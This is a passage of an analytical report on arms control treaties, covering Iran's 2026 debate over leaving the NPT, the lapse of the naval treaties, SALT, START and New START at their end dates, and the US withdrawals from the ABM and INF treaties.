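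Eleven days later, Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported that lawmakers had submitted a bill to leave the treaty. By late October there were ten such proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*, relaying Al Jazeera. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of possible withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity". But the National Security Council would make the decision and the supreme leader would have the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

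The head of that council, Mohsen Rezaei, said it was unclear whether Iran would remain a party to the treaty after another war, according to *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026), an article from the hawkish Middle East Forum. The threat to leave can deter an attack only while Iran is still a member. Leaving could also provoke an attack. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, warned that leaving might suggest Iran was heading for a bomb and give other countries grounds to act against it.

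Complaints about the nuclear powers' failure to disarm are part of the Iranian debate. In October the Paydari Front, a hardline party, objected that the treaty allows some states to have nuclear weapons and not others. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, has said that any party that keeps a nuclear arsenal should be held accountable for it. But Iranian politicians talk far more about the attacks, which have little to do with the NPT's permanence. A state with a large stock of enriched uranium can also make a threat of withdrawal that other states take seriously, which most of the non-nuclear states that wanted leverage in 1995 could not do.

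At the end of November 2026, Iran was still a party to the NPT. TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* quotes Baghaei as saying on 23 November that the foreign ministry had received no decision to withdraw. He repeated this at a briefing shortly before a regional summit in Tehran on 3 and 4 December, according to Mehr News' *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats*. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, head of parliament's national security committee, said members were ready to pass a withdrawal law quickly if the leadership asked for one. Iran would still have to give three months' notice after that.

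Iran has remained in the NPT without allowing the inspections that membership requires, though Baghaei maintains that it is meeting its obligations. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it first condemned the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*.

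## What happened when arms limits reached their end dates?

The parties to the NPT made their treaty permanent, but five agreements limiting warships or nuclear forces expired between 1936 and 2026. A sixth, SALT II, never entered into force, but both sides observed it for years, and its end date also passed. The table compares the six by what would happen by default at the end date, whether a successor was ready, whether the parties kept to the limits afterwards, and what they built.

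| Agreement and end date | Default | Successor | Limits afterwards | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 31 December 1936 | Continue until two years after a party's notice | Weaker treaty, without Japan | Three parties kept the cap on ship size until 1938 | Larger battleships |
| London Naval Treaty, 31 December 1936 | Lapse, except for rules on submarine warfare | Weaker treaty, without Japan | No caps on total tonnage | Japanese cruisers with heavier guns |
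| SALT I Interim Agreement, 3 October 1977 | Lapse | Still under negotiation | Both sides kept to them | More warheads on the permitted launchers |
| SALT II, 31 December 1985 (never in force) | Lapse | None | Both sides kept to the main limits until the United States exceeded one in November 1986 | Bombers with cruise missiles; new Soviet missiles |
| START I, 5 December 2009 | Lapse | In force 14 months later | Forces stayed below the old caps | Russia's Yars missile |
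| New START, 5 February 2026 | Lapse | None | No public sign of a breach by December 2026 | No confirmed increase; American money to reopen submarine tubes |

### The naval treaties

The Washington treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in five navies. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added caps on American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended a pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

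The London treaty would lapse at the end of 1936 if nobody acted, but the Washington treaty would end then only if a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. If Japan had waited until March 1935, the Washington treaty would have lasted until March 1937.

Japan's navy had resented its lower limit since 1922. At talks in London in the autumn of 1934, Japanese delegates demanded an equal ceiling for the largest fleets, and the Americans and British refused. The treaty ended because Japan wanted to leave, and the end date only set the earliest day it could. A modern supreme interests clause would have let Japan withdraw sooner, perhaps during the dispute over its 1931 seizure of Manchuria.

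Neither treaty provided for inspections, and several navies cheated while the limits were in force. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, but they eventually displaced more than 11,000. Italy's Zara-class cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit, as the British discovered in 1936 when one needed repairs at Gibraltar. The United States completed two aircraft carriers at about 36,000 tons instead of 33,000, relying on a disputed reading of a clause about protecting existing ships.

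Japan also prepared for the end date. It gave the Mogami cruisers 6.1-inch guns, as the London treaty required for ships of their category, but designed them so that 8-inch guns would fit later. The navy installed the larger guns in 1939 and 1940. In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns. Work on the first one, the *Yamato*, began in November 1937. At about 64,000 tons, it was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

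Britain started building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the Washington and London naval treaties ended, and three more later that year. Their declared tonnage came to 175,000, a third of Britain's old allowance. The Washington treaty would have let navies start replacing their ageing battleships in 1931, but the London treaty made them wait until 1937, so the new construction was not simply a result of expiry. If the Washington treaty had continued, Britain could still have built new ships, but it would have had to scrap old ones to stay within its allowance.

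The parties met in London in December 1935 to negotiate a successor, but Japan walked out on 15 January 1936. In March the United States, Britain and France signed a second London treaty, which dropped the caps on total tonnage but kept the 35,000-ton limit for each ship. It also lowered the limit on guns to 14 inches, provided Japan agreed by April 1937. Japan did not, so the Americans gave their new battleships 16-inch guns. In 1938, after Japan had refused to say what it was building, the three governments raised the limit on ship size to 45,000 tons.

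The great expansion came only in July 1940, when the US Congress authorised another 1,325,000 tons of warships. That was more than twice the old American cap on battleships, though it covered other types too. Germany's recent defeat of France explains the law much better than the end of a treaty three and a half years earlier.

One part of the 1930 London treaty had no end date. It forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting the people on board to safety, unless the ships resisted. Germany accepted the rule in 1936, but the permanent rule was no more effective than the caps that had lapsed, as both German and American submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the Second World War.

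### SALT I and SALT II

The Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. When it expired after five years, on 3 October 1977, the two governments were still negotiating SALT II. In late September each had announced separately that it would do nothing inconsistent with the old limits if the other showed the same restraint. These statements did not require ratification, and either government could withdraw its statement at any time.

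Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed SALT II in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers at first, and 2,250 later. No more than 1,320 of these could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles or bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of New START's expiry, describes this less exactly as a refusal to ratify.

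Both governments observed SALT II's main limits anyway. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he chose to dismantle a missile submarine to stay within the limits.

SALT II would have expired on 31 December 1985 if it had entered into force. The following May, Reagan announced that it would no longer guide American decisions. On 28 November 1986 the US Air Force brought its 131st bomber with cruise missiles into service, which took the United States over the treaty's limit of 1,320. The Soviet Union said it would keep to the limits for the time being.

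The end date may have made it easier for Reagan to abandon SALT II, but he mainly blamed Soviet violations, including a new mobile missile and the encryption of data from missile tests. His administration had also disliked the treaty from the start. The limits lasted nine years after the Interim Agreement expired, partly because they left room for the weapons both sides most wanted. The Interim Agreement capped launchers but not warheads, and during the 1970s each side added thousands of warheads to its missiles.

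No treaty in force capped American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces between October 1977 and December 1994, when START I took effect. For most of that time the two governments relied on informal restraint. This gap qualifies a common claim, made by the Federation of American Scientists among others, that New START's expiry in 2026 left long-range nuclear forces without a treaty-bound cap for the first time since 1972.

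### The gap after START I

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 December 2009, after 15 years. The parties could have extended it for five years, and Article XVII required them to meet at least a year before it expired to consider an extension. They met but preferred to negotiate a new treaty. Russia particularly wanted to end the permanent American monitoring at its missile factory in Votkinsk.

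Negotiators did not finish a successor to START I before it expired. On 4 December 2009, Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev declared that they would continue to work together in the spirit of START I. They signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011.

Their declaration could preserve restraint on numbers but not inspections, because foreign inspectors need a legal right to enter military bases and immunity while they are there. The American inspectors left Votkinsk as the treaty expired, and inspections resumed only in April 2011, about 16 months later. For *Nukes Without Limits?*, Dumbacher (2026) interviewed Michael Elliott, who represented the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks. He explained that estimates of the other side's forces become less precise without inspections, and cautious commanders then tend to ask for more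 weapons.

The gap did little visible harm. Both countries had far fewer deployed warheads than START I allowed, and both planned further cuts. The Moscow Treaty also remained in force, but its ceiling of 2,200 deployed warheads applied only at the end of 2012. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) notes that the Moscow Treaty had fewer monitoring provisions than START I.

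The main new weapon was Russia's Yars, a land-based missile with several warheads. It resembled an older missile that START I counted as carrying only one warhead, and the treaty barred parties from adding warheads to an existing type. Russia's missile forces planned to deploy Yars after START I expired, so the end date had an effect, though a small one compared with the overall decline in warheads.

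### New START's extension and suspension

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A third cap, of 800, also counted launchers and bombers that were not deployed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this cap was meant to stop either side from holding a large reserve for a sudden expansion. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry.

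The single extension allowed by New START's Article XIV almost went unused. For three years of his first term, Donald Trump held few constructive arms control talks with Russia. In late 2020 he offered a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia rejected those conditions. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021 and agreed with Vladimir Putin to a full five-year extension, which they completed on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired. Biden did not need the Senate's approval because the treaty the Senate had approved in 2010 already contained the option to extend.

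If the 2020 U.S. presidential election had gone the other way, New START might well have expired on its end date. Neither the United States nor Russia had broken the caps or decided it needed more weapons. As in the earlier hypothetical example of failed extensions, a useful limit nearly lapsed for reasons that had little to do with its merits.

Inspections had already stopped. New START allowed each side 18 a year at the other's bases, but both governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty. Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that future arms control talks include Britain and France.

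Russia then stopped exchanging data about its nuclear forces, and the United States did the same in response. *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (Isachenkov, March 2023) reported a senior Russian diplomat's statement that Moscow had also stopped giving notice of missile tests. Russia soon clarified that it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Dumbacher mentions that the two countries still exchange launch notices, so this modest safeguard has continued after New START ended.

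Russia said it would keep to the caps during the suspension, and it seems largely to have done so. The US State Department found no "large-scale activity above the Treaty limits". It reported that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it at times. The Federation of American Scientists points out that American officials based this judgement on satellites and other intelligence, without inspections.

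### Putin's offer of another year

On 22 September 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's central limits for one year after it expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but later said "if it expires, it expires", according to Good Authority's *Good to Know*. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry said on 4 February 2026 that it had received no formal reply, and that the treaty expired the next day.

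The two governments had already used New START's only extension, and the only quick option left was an informal promise like the one Putin had offered. Officials on both sides have since discussed the expiry as if someone had refused to extend the treaty. Trump wrote on 5 February that instead of extending it, American experts should work on a better one. In July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed Washington for the lack of an extension in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026).

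Just before New START expired, American and Russian representatives meeting in Abu Dhabi reportedly considered observing its limits informally for six months while they began arms control talks. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, called it a reported "handshake deal". The Federation of American Scientists noted that neither president had agreed to it. No government has published a text.

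### The case for letting the limits lapse

The American argument starts from Russia's conduct. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends Trump's decision and quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who argued that Russia had flouted the treaty for years before it stopped implementing it in 2023, so continuing to observe the limits would have bound only the United States. Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee made a similar complaint in 2023, saying that agreements without enforcement did nothing for American security.

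Rubio's complaint is strongest on verification, because Russia had denied the United States the inspections and data it was entitled to. It is weaker on the caps, since the State Department's own reports found at most a small, temporary excess. But some of the experts Dumbacher discusses think a cap without verification has no value, because the United States could not be sure that Russia was complying.

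The second argument is about China, which New START never covered. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China has about 620 warheads and considers its arsenal the fastest growing in the world, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) cites an expected total of 1,000 by 2030. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, argued that limits from 2010 were no longer relevant under these conditions. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told Dumbacher that China's expansion gives the United States more targets to cover. He favours a modest "upload" of additional warheads onto existing missiles.

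Others besides Trump's supporters hold this view. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, Biden's senior adviser on arms control, said the United States might need more deployed warheads within a few years if its rivals did not change course. But Biden did not order an increase.

DiNanno's third objection was that New START left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia has many more of these than the United States, which he called an "intolerable disadvantage". The Senate had already asked for talks on these weapons when it approved New START in 2010, but Russia showed little interest, with or without a treaty in force.

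### The case for keeping them

Supporters of the limits reply that more American warheads would not solve the problem of two nuclear rivals. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, asked how anyone could expect Russia and China not to respond by adding more of their own. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) argues that the existing American force, with more than 1,550 warheads on nearly 700 missiles and bombers, is ample to deter any adversary.

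Rose Gottemoeller, the chief U.S. negotiator of New START, warned a Senate committee that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if both abandoned the treaty's limits. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how much each country could add to its deployed force.

| Force | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more warheads | About 400 more |
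| Submarine missiles | 400–500 more in practice; 800–900 in theory | 200–300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds of weapons |

The Federation thinks loading everything to the maximum would nearly double both arsenals, but considers this very unlikely. Bombers could take on hundreds of weapons within days or weeks, though keeping armed bombers at their bases would expose the weapons to accidents and attacks. Submarines would have to return to port in turn, which would take many months. American land-based missiles would need more time and staff than an already late modernisation programme can easily spare. Elliott likewise expects the Pentagon to avoid anything that competes with its new missiles, submarines and bombers, on which it plans to spend about a trillion dollars over the next decade.

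These constraints weaken the case for rejecting Putin's offer in particular. The growth of China's arsenal may be a good reason not to sign another ten-year treaty with the 2010 limits. But the United States could have accepted an informal one-year promise and kept planning a larger force, giving up only the warheads it could have added that year. It could also have dropped the promise as soon as it caught Russia cheating.

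A government might still have reasons to refuse. A one-year promise can last much longer, as it did with SALT II, whose limits Reagan observed for years after campaigning against them. Accepting the offer might also have suggested that Russia could stop inspections and keep the caps it liked without consequence. By 2026 neither side had inspected the other's bases for almost six years, so each further year of limits would have relied on older information.

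On balance, the offer seems to have been worth accepting, because Washington would have given up little and gained time to negotiate. But the benefit would probably also have been small if Russia has kept to the caps without an agreement.

### Forces and restraint since February 2026

On 11 February 2026, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did not exceed them. He added that Russia had reason to think the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. Unlike in 1977, the American government has made no matching public promise. DiNanno said only that the United States had warheads in reserve and could use them if the president ordered it.

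No public report up to December 2026 shows Russia or the United States above the old caps, but outsiders have little data to judge by. SIPRI (2026) notes that the two countries no longer publish totals for the forces New START covered. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world's military stockpiles held 9,745 warheads in January 2026, about 130 more than a year before. A SIPRI (2026) table puts deployed warheads at 4,012, up from 3,912. Both increases came before New START expired, so they did not depend on the lifting of its limits.

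The United States also made its clearest preparations before the treaty expired. Under New START, the US Navy had closed four missile tubes on each of its Ohio-class submarines. In July 2025, seven months before the treaty ended and two months before Putin made his offer, Congress provided $62 million to reopen them, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. The navy has 14 of these submarines, not ten as stated in TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean for America’s*, so 56 tubes were closed. At the current average of four or five warheads per missile, those tubes could hold roughly 220 to 280 more warheads. Reopening them could take months or years, and the Federation of American Scientists expects some resistance within the government.

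The United States may also be changing its plans for its nuclear weapons. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) cites an NBC report from August that the Pentagon was studying a strategy with more emphasis on shorter-range nuclear weapons. New START never limited these weapons, so the United States could have adopted such a strategy while the treaty was in force.

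### Talks without limits

Trump wanted a successor treaty that included China. On 6 February China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage because the two largest nuclear powers had to cut first. He also urged the United States to respond positively to Russia's offer on the limits, which did not apply to China. On 17 February a US official said Washington had proposed multilateral talks since the treaty expired.

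In May, Trump discussed a cap on American, Russian and Chinese warheads with Xi Jinping in Beijing and said he had received a very positive response, according to the Associated Press's *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Days later, Xi and Putin issued a joint statement calling the United States irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START, The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reported. They also criticised Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system. In August, six months after New START expired, Kommersant reported that Washington had refused to hold a dialogue under current conditions.

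The three presidents met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points, the last of which promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing proliferation. The declaration contains no caps, dates or inspections. It repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a sentence Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985.

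China's position may have changed. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement before the meeting left out the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before China would negotiate. But Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that China still insists on those cuts. The omission is weak evidence of a new policy, and Trump's account suggests that China still makes the demand in some form. He told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether the United States will reduce its arsenal by 2,000 weapons.

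Russia has conditions too. In October, Peskov called for urgent talks but said they could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. France had announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size. A successor that satisfied both Washington and Moscow would need at least five parties, three of which have never accepted numerical limits on their nuclear forces.

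### What did New START's expiry cause?

Most of what people regret about the end of New START happened before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped almost six years earlier, and regular data exchanges stopped three years earlier. China began its build-up while the treaty was in force. Strategic talks between Washington and Moscow broke off after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. An indefinite treaty would not have prevented any of this, since Russia could have suspended it in the same way.

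The expiry ended the legal caps and some duties that had survived the suspension, at least on paper. One was each side's promise not to interfere with the satellites and other systems the other used to monitor compliance. Dumbacher warns that if an early-warning satellite now fails or goes blind, analysts may be quicker to suspect an attack. The parties also lost the commission where they could raise disputes, although Russia had already stopped attending.

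The known end date also affected what the two governments did before it arrived. Congress could schedule the work on the submarine tubes for March 2026 because it knew the treaty would have ended by then. Under a permanent treaty, the president would first have had to announce a withdrawal. But the approaching date probably also prompted Putin's offer and the talks in Abu Dhabi. The two governments made poor use of this opportunity to bargain, but they might not have had one under a permanent treaty that had been suspended.

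It is hard to know whether New START would still exist if it had been permanent. Trump considered it a bad deal and had withdrawn from the INF Treaty in his first term, so he might have given three months' notice and withdrawn. But Putin suspended the treaty instead of leaving it, and Biden then left it in place for two years and Trump for another, although either could have withdrawn. All three presidents seem to have found it easier to keep a partly working treaty than to end it, and they might have kept it longer if it had no end date.

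If both countries have stayed within the old caps, such a treaty would so far have made little difference to the number of deployed weapons. It would matter more once one of them decided to add warheads, because that government would have to withdraw or openly violate the treaty, and its rivals and domestic critics would have time to object. Since February 2026, either president has been able to order an increase without taking either step.

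## Why did the ABM and INF treaties end although they had no end date?

The ABM and INF treaties between Washington and Moscow had no end date, but each ended after the United States gave six months' notice under the treaty's supreme interests clause. The ABM Treaty was in force from October 1972 to June 2002, and the INF Treaty from June 1988 to August 2019. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted to build missile defenses that the treaty banned. It left the INF Treaty because, it said, Russia had violated the treaty by building banned missiles.

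### What the ABM Treaty limited

The ABM Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's long-range missiles. Its supporters reasoned that if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through, so limiting defences should also slow the growth of offensive forces. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (Federation of American Scientists) barred either side from defending its whole territory, and from developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, and the United States briefly operated a site in North Dakota before Congress stopped funding it in 1976.

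The parties had to review the ABM Treaty every five years, but it stayed in force whatever they concluded. In 1977 they agreed that it was working well and needed no amendment. The August 1988 review went badly because the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at a country's edges, facing outward. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record President Reagan asking his advisers whether to declare the radar a material breach. The White House publicly threatened to do so in a statement of 8 August (Reagan Library, 1988).

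The review lasted eight days and settled nothing. The American delegation complained afterwards that the Soviet Union would correct its violations only in return for unacceptable concessions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988). But the United States stayed in the treaty, and in the autumn of 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar was a violation and agreed to dismantle it.

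### The failed amendments of the 1990s

The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 left parts of its missile defence network in several new states, and it was unclear which of them the ABM Treaty bound. The United States also wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty permitted these, but the parties had never agreed how to distinguish them from the defences it banned.

In September 1997 five governments signed a package of agreements in New York to settle both questions. A memorandum named Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Two further statements set different rules for slower and faster interceptors, according to the Arms Control Association's summary. The parties could deploy interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second, as long as they did not test them against targets faster than 5 kilometres per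 second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same test limits applied to faster interceptors, but each side would judge for itself whether those complied with the treaty.

The package never took effect. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000 together with START II, the treaty on further cuts to long-range forces. According to Woolf's *Nuclear Arms Control* (2003), parliament attached the condition that START II could not enter into force until the United States approved the ABM documents. President Clinton never sent them to the Senate, where missile defence had strong support. The Heritage Foundation's *Flouting the Constitution* accused him of avoiding the Senate to put a new treaty into practice without its consent. Representatives of all five states sat on the treaty's commission anyway, according to SIPRI's *Ballistic missile defence*.

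Clinton also wanted to change the treaty so that the United States could defend its whole territory against a small attack. His administration announced in January 1999 that it would seek amendments, but Russia would not agree to them. In September 2000, Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. George W. Bush's administration proposed that the two countries set the treaty aside together, but Putin refused that too.

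### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the diplomatic note, in which the United States had to state the extraordinary events that jeopardised its supreme interests. According to the note, a number of states and other groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, and some had recently shown they were prepared to use them against the United States. Several states were also developing long-range missiles. The United States had therefore concluded that it must build defences for its territory, its forces abroad and its allies. It did not rely in the note on a 1972 American statement linking the treaty's future to limits on offensive weapons.

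The recent events referred to were the attacks of 11 September, in which the terrorists used airliners. Senator Jack Reed pointed out that terrorists were more likely to use planes or ships than long-range missiles (Boese 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*). The spread of missile technology was a better reason, but it had been under way for decades, so it only loosely fit the term "extraordinary events". These objections had no legal effect, because the clause let Washington judge for itself. Putin called the decision mistaken but acknowledged the American right to leave, in a statement that Russia's ambassador sent to the United Nations (Lavrov 2001, *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*).

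The president alone decided to leave the ABM Treaty, although the United States had needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate to join it. In June 2002, 31 members of the House of Representatives sued to stop the withdrawal, arguing that the president needed the agreement of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, six months after the treaty ended.

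Russia's immediate response was mild. Putin said the American decision did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already overcome missile defences. On 14 June 2002, the day after the treaty ended, the Russian foreign ministry declared that Russia no longer considered itself bound by START II. *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II* (Boese 2002) calls this step more symbolic than substantive, since START II had never entered into force and the two presidents had signed the Moscow Treaty three weeks earlier.

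Still, START II would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, and the Moscow Treaty did not. One incoming warhead can destroy all the warheads on such a missile, so each side has a reason to fire first in a crisis. After START II collapsed, Russia announced that it would keep about 138 of its ten-warhead SS-18 missiles until at least 2015, according to Woolf. The ban might have failed anyway, since Russia had made it depend on ABM documents that the Senate was unlikely to approve.

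### Did leaving the ABM Treaty do harm?

In a June 2002 article included in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002), US deputy defense secretary Paul Wolfowitz wrote that he was fully confident the ABM Treaty exit would not cause an arms race with Russia. For about a decade he seemed to be right, as both countries reduced their deployed warheads and signed New START in 2010. A supporter of the exit said in the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* that the sky "most definitely did not fall".

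Dodge (2020), in *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, adds that the ABM Treaty had not restrained offensive weapons. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s. One analyst she cites thinks the treaty helped this build-up by sparing Moscow an expensive competition in defences. Her figures show that limiting defences was not enough to stop the Soviet Union from adding warheads, but not how many it would have added if the United States had been building a nationwide defence.

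Critics of the US exit from the ABM Treaty point to several new weapons that Putin presented on 1 March 2018, including a gliding warhead that manoeuvres at very high speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. According to TASS's *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*, he described them as Russia's answer to the end of the treaty. Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, thinks the history supports Putin's account, because Russia first tested the gliding warhead in about 2004, two years after the treaty ended.

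That date could also count against Putin's account. Engineers are unlikely to design and fly such a weapon within two years. Soviet designers had already worked on gliders in the 1980s, when Reagan was planning a defence in space and the ABM Treaty was in force, so the treaty did not prevent the idea. The US exit may still have given Russia a reason to revive and fund the programme. Putin also had a motive to blame Washington, because he was speaking less than three weeks before a presidential election.

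Acton also attributes part of China's build-up to American missile defences. China has put several warheads on some of its long-range missiles, and in 2021 it tested a glider launched from orbit. An American general responsible for defending North America said that China wanted to be sure that weapons surviving an American first strike could get through the defences. But China has also added missiles for other reasons, such as a possible war over Taiwan, and nobody has established how much of the build-up is due to missile defences.

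Leaving the ABM Treaty gained the United States little protection. Acton reports that its defence against long-range missiles succeeded in 11 of 19 tests, none of which involved more than one such missile at a time. He adds that the United States did not need to leave, because the treaty would have let it place 100 interceptors in North Dakota and it has only 44, in Alaska and California.

He is right about the number, but the ABM Treaty also banned any defence of the whole country, wherever the interceptors stood. Interceptors in North Dakota would also have had trouble protecting all of Alaska and Hawaii. The United States would probably have needed an amendment even for a small national system, and Russia had already refused one.

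The Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* acknowledges that forty-four interceptors do not threaten Russia's arsenal. The ABM Treaty mattered to Moscow more because it assured Russia that the number would stay small, and that assurance ended in 2002. Golden Dome, the American missile defence plan that Xi and Putin criticised in 2026, includes interceptors in space, which the treaty would have prohibited. On balance, the American withdrawal seems to have done some harm, mostly long after 2002. The harm is easier to see in the kinds of weapons Russia built and the obstacles to new talks than in the number of warheads.

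### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. Both had finished by 1991.

Since 2014 the State Department had publicly accused Russia of violating the INF treaty with a new cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed a party to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could look legal, but by Coats's account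 they together gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

Russia denied this and said that the missile could fly no further than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed one to foreign military officers, but it is hard to judge a missile's range by looking at it. NATO supported the American accusation. The United States kept much of its evidence secret, so outsiders had to take the charge partly on trust. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If it did fly that far, the American charge was correct.

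Russia made three main countercharges:

- American target missiles, which the United States used to test its defences, resembled banned missiles.
- Armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile.
- The launchers at American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors.

The United States rejected all three complaints. The one about launchers was the most serious, because the US Navy fires Tomahawks from very similar launchers on its ships. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a launcher of this type on land. The Pentagon said the launchers in Europe had a different configuration and could not fire Tomahawks. The test showed that Russia's concern had a technical basis, though it did not prove a violation.

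### China, the American withdrawal and the moratorium

China was never a party to the INF Treaty. In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly invited other countries to accept the treaty's ban, without success. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. China again refused to join in 2019.

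The INF Treaty banned these missiles worldwide, so it kept American ones out of Asia as well as Europe, but a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *U.S. Suspends Compliance With INF Treaty, Gives Russia 6 Months* (2019), describes it as a ban on stationing them in Europe.

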